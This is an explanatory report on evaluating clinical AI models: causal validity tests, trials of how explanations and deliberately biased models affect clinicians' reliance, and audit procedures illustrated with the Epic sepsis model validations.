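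The network can also override the mechanism in the equation. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin when they eat, so their records often show glucose rising after a dose. If N takes insulin doses as an input and meals are poorly recorded, N may learn that insulin raises glucose. The model would still fit past data well and its equation would still include the insulin term, but that term would no longer determine the model's response to insulin. A reviewer can test for this by asking the vendor to double the insulin dose in the simulation while leaving everything else the same. Predicted glucose should fall, and by an amount that agrees with experiments on patients.

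### Digital twins

Many vendors now call their models digital twins. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, reserve the term for a model of one particular patient that takes in new measurements over time and can support a specific decision or simulate plausible treatments. A calculator that estimates risk once from a few facts about the patient does not qualify. They conclude that obstetrics does not yet have fully working digital twins. Existing models of blood flow to the placenta explain how poor flow can restrict a baby's growth, but many use population averages instead of the patient's own values.

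Pregnancy also shows why diabetes is an unusually favourable case. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, may involve the placenta, the immune system, the lining of the blood vessels and the mother's heart. Nobody has equations that reliably connect all of these, and the same is true of the processes involved in sepsis. More measurements from a wearable device can improve predictions for these conditions, but the model will still be mainly associational.

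In drug development, "digital twin" usually has the narrower meaning of a model that predicts how a trial participant would do in the control group, without the new treatment (Koyun, 2026, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*). Researchers can use these predictions to make a trial's estimate of the treatment effect more precise, but the estimate still comes from the randomised comparison. A model meant to simulate the effect itself has to meet a higher standard.

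Koyun devised a test for that claim. He collected 9,996 comparisons between a treatment and a control group from 7,207 completed trials, and asked models to predict the difference in outcomes. He then repeated the test with the treatment hidden from the model. A model can do well without knowing the treatment, for example by learning what difference is typical for a given disease and outcome. Koyun therefore measures the share of error that disappears when the model knows the treatment:

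interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment shown / error with it hidden)

For trials with yes-or-no outcomes, a conventional model trained on the trial registry had 21 percent less error than a guess that every treatment has the average effect. The same model trained without information about the treatment had 30 percent less, so the conventional model's interventional skill was −0.12. The language model Claude Sonnet 5, which read each trial's protocol, scored 0.20. When Koyun swapped the two groups in the protocol, Claude's prediction changed sign in 86 percent of comparisons, which suggests that it was using the treatment. It may also have relied partly on published results in its training data. Koyun tried to rule this out by testing an older open model, Llama 3.1, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. It scored 0.01, with a margin of error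 too wide to settle the question.

When a vendor says that a product simulates treatment, a hospital committee can ask the vendor to run the model on past trials twice, once with the treatment shown to the model and once with it hidden. If the predictions are no better with the treatment shown, the hospital has no reason to use the product to choose between treatments.

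## Testing how explanations affect clinicians' decisions

People often defend explanations as a safeguard, arguing that a doctor who can see why a model predicted a high risk can spot a bad prediction and ignore it. US guidance likewise asks developers to let clinicians review the logic behind a recommendation. To test whether explanations help in this way, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without them. Checking an explanation against the model cannot settle the question, because it does not measure what clinicians do.

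### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many studies measure whether explanations raise clinicians' trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers aim for "appropriate trust" instead. The corresponding behaviour, appropriate reliance, is following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, or automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

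In a hypothetical example, clinicians make a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 100 patients with a model's help, and an explanation makes the model's advice more persuasive whether that advice is right or wrong.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct diagnoses if the model is right for 80 patients | Correct diagnoses if it is right for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |
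| Prediction and explanation | 85% | 60% | 76 | 62.5 |

Clinicians accept more advice from both models when they see the explanation, so a survey might record more trust in both. But the explanation improves decisions only with the better model. It leads to 15 more correct diagnoses for every 100 right predictions and 30 fewer for every 100 wrong ones, so it helps only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. An explanation that protected against the model's errors would lead clinicians to accept fewer wrong predictions.

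To separate these effects, a study needs clinicians to judge comparable cases under several conditions. Cases judged without a model give a baseline, and cases judged with one show the effect of its advice. Giving some clinicians an explanation as well shows what it adds. A deliberately biased model, shown with and without an explanation, tests whether the explanation helps clinicians reject bad advice.

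### The 2023 trial of a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan used this design in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For every patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

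According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, participants saw the first two of the nine cases without a model, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six cases used a standard model, and the other three used a biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

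The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy without a model was 73.0 percent, and it changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
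|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The additional errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, which is consistent with some protection but not with a full recovery.

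Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the fault, because the maps highlighted only irrelevant areas. The maps correctly showed that the models were using the wrong information, so more faithful maps would not have solved the problem. A clinician had to recognise what the map highlighted, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction.

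The trial tested only heat maps, and a bar labelled "age 80 or over" might be easier to understand than a bright patch over a bone. But older people get pneumonia more often, so a clinician might also accept that bar as a good reason. The participants were young, with a median age of 34, and were answering an online survey, where a mistake could not hurt anyone.

### Later evidence on wrong advice

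Experienced clinicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

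Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested an alternative to explanations, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. They gave 259 clinicians cases of respiratory failure and compared their treatment decisions where the model's prediction was unreliable. Of these decisions, 62 percent were correct without a model, 50 percent when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and 55 percent when they instead saw a message that the model "defers to you".

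When the model deferred, the clinicians made a different kind of mistake, failing to treat 42 percent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 percent when they had no model. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The test also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction.

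### What explanations add to a good model

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, published up to May 2025. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no clear difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explaining wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the model, as a safeguard should. These counts do not weight studies by size, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

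The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a typical result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map added, but chance could explain the second gain.

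Explanations that make advice more persuasive can still be useful, especially where the advice is good and clinicians are too sceptical of it. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 participants looked for bleeding in brain scans. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice, and marking the suspicious area on the scan reduced underreliance. This is consistent with the JAMA trial, where explanations may have helped slightly with the standard model.

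### Explanations written by language models

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested several kinds of explanation on 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays, and found that explanations in words led to overreliance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in their title that *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

A larger experiment on skin disease, with nearly 800 participants, found that clinical training offers some protection against being misled. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training trusted language-model explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, who performed best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*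 makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect falls sharply with training but does not disappear. Clinicians in the JAMA trial were much easier to mislead, perhaps because several diseases can cause respiratory failure at once.

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

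| Output from GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over no help | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

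Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this, since radiologists overrode wrong advice more often when it included step-by-step reasoning than when it was a ranked list, but about as often as when it was a plain diagnosis. This evidence is also limited, because each version of GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases.

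Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases where the format could have made a difference.

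Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the risk that its errors will mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 points lower than the other group's after adjustment. This average includes the three cases without planted errors, so the difference on the flawed cases was probably greater. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

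These trials support the JAMA trial's finding that wrong advice can do substantial harm. Their results differ on whether explanations help, but none of the trials gives good reason to rely on an explanation as the main protection against a faulty model.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often want help with a decision more than an explanation of the model. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors at Singapore General Hospital about CARES-ML, which predicts death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours. The clinicians thought it was promising for ambiguous cases but would add little in routine ones. They trusted it less because its inputs were unclear and there was limited evidence that it improved patient outcomes. They also did not know how to respond to a given risk, or whose job it was to act on it.

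Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar mismatch. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output. Some clinicians learned what a system could do by experimenting with it. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they had little support for dealing with errors.

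In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers at two US hospitals about their deterioration alert, CONCERN. The alert shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient, and clicking the circle shows what contributed to it. Clinicians mostly judged the alert's accuracy by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient. But an early warning is most valuable when it correctly contradicts that impression, so this habit could lead staff to distrust the alerts they most need.

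When an alert surprised them, some of the clinicians checked the patient's chart or visited the bedside, which is sensible when the quality of the advice is uncertain. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* that doctors mainly need to know when to rely on a recommendation. CARES-ML, for example, might show how often similar predictions had been right for patients having the same operation.

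### Whether clinicians use models they cannot explain

Reviews often say that opacity keeps AI out of clinics. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* says that opacity limited adoption in high-stakes settings, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the barriers that "severely impede" clinical use.

Clinicians do not generally need to understand how a model works before they will use it. Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML routinely since 2023, although its users found the inputs opaque. Some clinicians using CONCERN understood it poorly, and others said they needed no detailed explanation because it was only one part of their assessment. In the Pakistani trial, about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, though none of them could have traced how it computed an answer.

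However, clinicians can use a model without letting it affect care. The staff in Singapore said they used CARES-ML as a matter of procedure. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system changed only 105 of 1,977 treatment decisions for breast cancer. The oncologists may already have agreed with most of its suggestions, so this does not necessarily mean that they distrusted it. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change.

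The interviews do support the weaker claim that opacity reduces trust. They cannot show how much opacity reduces use, because the researchers in Singapore interviewed only people who had used the tool. Usage logs would be better evidence. A hospital could record how often staff open a score and how often they then change a decision, add explanations on randomly chosen wards, and see whether either rate changes.

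### Taking a listed feature for a cause

A clinician could follow good advice, override bad advice and still misread the explanation. If insulin ranked first in the chart only because it was a proxy for diabetes, as in the simulated kidney patients, a doctor might correctly identify a high-risk patient and then harm her by stopping her insulin.

The interviews about CONCERN suggest that the risk is real. Many clinicians wanted to know which single feature or value had turned a patient's circle yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues say that many models cannot offer such a simple account, and that reading one as causal would be inaccurate. CONCERN relies partly on how often nurses record vital signs and write notes, which reflects nurses' worry and does not cause a patient's decline. Some nurses said they had changed their documentation, or would, to make the score match their own view of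 the patient. Doing so alters the score but not the patient's condition, though these nurses were not mistaken about the disease.

None of the experiments described here measured how often clinicians assume that a listed feature is a cause or a treatment target, so the size of this danger is unknown. Most of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed concerned diagnosis, where this mistake can easily go unnoticed because clinicians don't have to decide what to change.

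In a simple test, researchers could show all participants the same patient and predicted risk, but give only half of them a chart with insulin at the top. They would then ask everyone what to change to protect her kidneys. If more people in the group with the chart chose to stop insulin, the difference would estimate how often the chart causes the misreading.

### A small test before rollout

A hospital could run a small version of these experiments with 40 of the staff who will use the model, testing them on past cases with known outcomes.

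1. Each person judges four patients without the model and then eight with it. The hospital randomly chooses half of the staff to see explanations as well. It rotates the patients among conditions so that no condition gets all the easy ones.
2. The model is right for four of the eight patients and wrong for the other four. The organisers should use its real errors where they can, and include one whose explanation reveals an obvious fault. Other doctors should first confirm that the planted advice is wrong. The researchers behind *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* did this for simulated sepsis cases, and their pilot doctors agreed with 93 percent of the labels of safe and unsafe advice.
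3. The group with explanations also judges two extra patients for whom the organisers have shuffled the features and their contributions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty.
4. Everyone answers the question about what they would change for the patient taking insulin, with the chart shown only to the explanation group.
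5. Afterwards, the organisers tell participants which advice and explanations were wrong.

The test contains far more wrong advice than staff should meet in practice, so the analysts have to reweight the results. If the model is right for a share p of the hospital's patients, then:

expected accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

With the invented figures from the first table, clinicians who see explanations make the correct diagnosis 85 percent of the time when the model is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. If the model is right in 80 percent of cases (p = 0.8), their expected accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76 percent.

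Each group makes only 80 decisions on wrong advice, so the difference between groups is uncertain by at least 15 percentage points either way. The test could reveal harm as large as Dratsch and colleagues found, but not the 2-point difference that heat maps made in the JAMA trial. The committee should set its limits before seeing the results, and these findings should stop the rollout as planned:

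| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Expected accuracy with the model is no higher than accuracy without it. | Do not introduce the model in this form. |
| When the model is wrong, staff miss dangerous conditions that they usually catch on their own. | Stop until the hospital has added a safeguard, such as an independent first judgement, and repeated the test. |
| Staff with explanations follow wrong advice more often, and their expected accuracy is no higher than that of staff who see only predictions. | Remove the explanations, and introduce the model only if it passes without them. |
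| Staff find the shuffled explanations as convincing as the real ones. | Do not count the explanations as a safeguard. |
| Staff who see the chart are more likely to stop the insulin. | Withdraw the chart. Test any replacement with the same question. |

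## Auditing a clinical model before and after deployment

A test with 40 staff shows how people respond to a model's advice on chosen cases. A hospital also needs to know how the model performs on its ordinary patients, how it could fail there, and whether anyone would notice. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for finding out. It adapts a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for companies auditing their own AI, and it draws on failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list possible failures in advance.

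Liu and colleagues count even a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, such as by diagnosing skin cancer from the marks surgeons draw on the skin. The same flaw is likely to produce wrong outputs later.

### Steps, access and records

Hospitals rarely get a model's code, because vendors treat it as intellectual property. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. They also consider full access to the training data a low priority, because a neural network can make almost no errors on its training data and still perform badly in use. Auditors often need only a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, which patients they cover, and how the developers labelled and processed them.

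| Step | What the auditor does | Access needed | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended use | States which patients the model is for, who acts on its output and what should improve | The vendor's documents | Statement of intended use and impact |
| Map data and workflow | Traces each input from the bedside to the model, and each output to an action | Descriptions of the data, and interviews with staff | Datasheet, data flow diagram, model version |
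| List possible failures | Ranks them by severity, frequency and how easily staff would notice | Earlier evaluations and incident reports | Ranked list, with the scoring scale |
| Test | Compares outputs with outcomes, overall and in subgroups, and tries altered inputs | Outputs and patient data, both with times. Altered inputs also require a way to query the model, and retraining requires the model itself. | Test data, analysis code and all results |
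| Act | Recommends changing, restricting or withdrawing the model | Control of the workflow. Only the vendor can usually change the model. | Decision, reasons and the person responsible |
| Monitor | Repeats the main tests while the model is in use | Live inputs, outputs, treatments and outcomes | Log of scores, alerts, versions and responses, and the date of the next audit |

### Fixing the use and the outcome

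Suppose a hospital buys an alert for sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's own organs. The software scores every adult inpatient every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The committee writes that the alert's purpose is "to prompt an assessment for sepsis before the clinical team has begun treatment". Without the condition about treatment, the vendor could count an alert as a success even if it arrived an hour after the antibiotics. The committee should also state how far ahead the model predicts, which Ko (2026) includes among the basic controls for predictive models.

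The committee also has to check that the model predicts the outcome the hospital cares about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients face more obstacles to getting care.

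At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A calibration test would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions agreed well with recorded costs. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a different measure of need. This comparison required detailed patient data but no knowledge of how any disease works. Agyei's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) uses the case to illustrate what happens when nobody is clearly responsible for checking and correcting a clinical model.

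### Ranking the possible failures

The auditors next list ways the alert could fail and score each one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hip fracture detector, whose audit scored severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors can also score how hard the failure is to notice.

For the sepsis alert, a late warning might score 2 for severity and 4 for frequency. A broken connection that stops blood results from reaching the model might score 4 and 1. If the auditors multiply these scores, late warnings rank first, with 8 against 4. But the auditors can also score how hard each failure is to notice. Staff would easily notice a late warning (1) but might not notice missing blood results for weeks (4). Multiplying by this third score leaves late warnings at 8 and raises the broken connection to 16.

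The ranking therefore depends on subjective choices. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or using it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. They use it only to decide which failures to investigate first and to compare one audit with the next.

### What the sepsis alert catches

The hospital tests the alert on 1,000 past admissions, with these invented results:

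| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 42 | 186 | 228 |
| No alert | 28 | 744 | 772 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The alert catches 42 of the 70 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 60 percent. Of its 228 alerts, 42 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 18 percent.

The auditors then compare the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic order. In 22 of the 42 cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alert. Only 20 of the 70 sepsis patients had an alert that could have brought treatment forward, so the useful sensitivity is 29 percent. Staff would have to respond to about 11 alerts for each useful one (228/20).

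An antibiotic order doesn't prove that the doctor suspected sepsis, because surgeons often order antibiotics to prevent infection. The auditors should therefore read the notes of the 22 patients before dismissing all of those alerts as late. They don't need access to the model's internals for any of this, but they do need the times of the alerts and antibiotic orders. If their spreadsheet recorded only whether each patient had an alert, they could calculate the 60 percent figure but not the 29 percent.

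### Testing on local patients

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) distinguishes temporal validation, on patients from another period, from geographic validation, on patients from another site. A hospital buying a model needs both kinds of validation, which it can get by testing the model on its own recent patients. The test also has to include enough cases, because with only 70 sepsis patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the alert's sensitivity runs from 48 to 71 percent.

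Tests on past records can miss problems that appear in live use, so the hospital should next run the alert in silent mode, where the software calculates scores but staff do not see them. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a guide to clinical AI, warns that the number of alerts and the rate of false alarms in silent mode sometimes differ substantially from those in the validation study.

Checking calibration requires only the model's outputs and the patients' outcomes. If the 228 patients with alerts had an average predicted risk of 30 percent, the predictions imply about 68 cases of sepsis, but 42 occurred. A nurse who took the 30 percent literally would overestimate the risk. The auditors should repeat the comparison for low, medium and high predicted risks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

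### Testing subgroups

An overall error rate can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. The hip fracture detector was wrong in 2.5 percent of cases overall. When the auditors read its errors, they saw many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled every such patient in the data and found that the error rate among them was 50 percent. Standard comparisons by age, sex or ethnicity would not have revealed this.

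Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a chest drain and 0.77 for images without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

For the sepsis alert, the auditors might compare patients by age, sex, ethnicity and ward, and then by features that could hide or imitate sepsis, such as cancer treatment that suppresses the immune system. Estimates from small groups are uncertain. If the alert caught 6 of 10 sepsis patients in one group, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as tentative findings to confirm in a larger sample.

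### Removing clinicians' actions and checking times

Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. A model that uses these orders as inputs can predict sepsis well by detecting that a doctor already suspects it. The most direct way to check for this is to retrain the model without these inputs, usually with the vendor's help, and compare the two versions on the same patients. Auditors who can only query the model could blank out the inputs, but the resulting records may be unlike any in the model's training data.

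A hospital that has only a model's timestamped scores can discard those produced after a patient's first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis, then measure how well the remaining scores predict sepsis. Whether a model should use clinicians' actions depends on its purpose. A doctor's suspicion is useful to a model that forecasts how many intensive care beds the hospital will need tomorrow, but an alert that repeats the suspicion to the same doctor gives that doctor no new information.

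The auditors must also check that each input was available at the time of the prediction. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30, a research database may store the result under 8:00. A test of the model's 8:15 prediction would then use a result that nobody had until 9:30. Diagnosis codes are a common source of the same error, because billing staff often assign them after the patient has gone home.

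To check whether the vendor's test used information that was not yet available at the time of prediction, auditors can choose 50 past predictions, reconstruct what the record system contained at those moments, and compare this with the test inputs. They need data with entry times but do not need access to the model. Running the model in silent mode is a further check, because a live model cannot use results that do not exist yet. Attribution plots can help auditors decide which inputs to trace first.

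### Evaluations of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. At a standard alert threshold, the model identified 33 percent of sepsis patients, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as a reason for further testing.

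Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

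In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated its performance three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs of treatment.

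| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

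The fall to 0.47 probably has other causes too. An earlier cut-off gives the model less information about each patient. The researchers also scored each stay by its highest prediction, which tends to give higher scores to patients whose predictions cover a longer period. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. Even if these effects explain some of the drop, a hospital that relied on the 0.87 would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to give early warnings.

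*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other studies of the first version obtained AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across more than 900,000 patients, but results varied so much between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to performance at any one of them.

### The second version

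Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model first.

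| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged at that threshold who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

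The new version outperformed the old one at all four, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the fault Kamran and colleagues had exposed.

The table also shows why each hospital needs its own test. A threshold of 37 would catch 60 percent of cases at Emory but fewer at Michigan, where catching 60 percent required a threshold of 14. The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours. Many of those patients were probably well enough to go home from the emergency department, which makes them easy to rank below sepsis patients.

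The last row of the table affects how to interpret the 60 percent. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counts them as missed, the alert's sensitivity is 0.70 × 60, or 42 percent. No model could have given much warning for patients who arrived already so ill, but a committee should know that the 60 percent excludes them.

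Staff would also see many false alarms. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and only one in every 24 to 69 scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and simulated a rule that does so for eight hours after the first.

An early alert may still come later than a doctor would want. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition Epic used to train the new version. At Emory, the model's correct alerts typically came 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria.

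As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A committee should therefore record which version it has before relying on any of these results.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

Auditors usually begin with the vendor's published study, which they can read against TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report. The items include the source and dates of the data, who was eligible, how and when the researchers measured each predictor and the outcome, how they chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how well the model performed, including in important subgroups. The researchers should also say whether others can obtain the data and code, and what users should do when an input is missing.

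PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods were sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate the concern about quality or bias as low, high or unclear. They also judge applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

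A recurring concern is that a model's predictors may also form part of the outcome. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A model that takes antibiotics as an input is therefore partly predicting its own input, an error that Wan and colleagues call incorporation bias. They cite a review of 62 studies of covid-19 models in which only a few had a low risk of bias.

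A study can report all 27 items even if its model is bad. It can also have a low risk of bias but cover patients who differ from the hospital's. The committee should use these tools to decide what to ask the vendor and what to test locally.

### Deciding what to do

Liu and colleagues divide the possible responses to an audit by who can carry them out. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its approved use. Hospitals can add human checks, restrict the model to certain patients or stop using it. Restricting the model can protect patients for whom it fails, but it may create a two-tier service if those patients have no equally good alternative.

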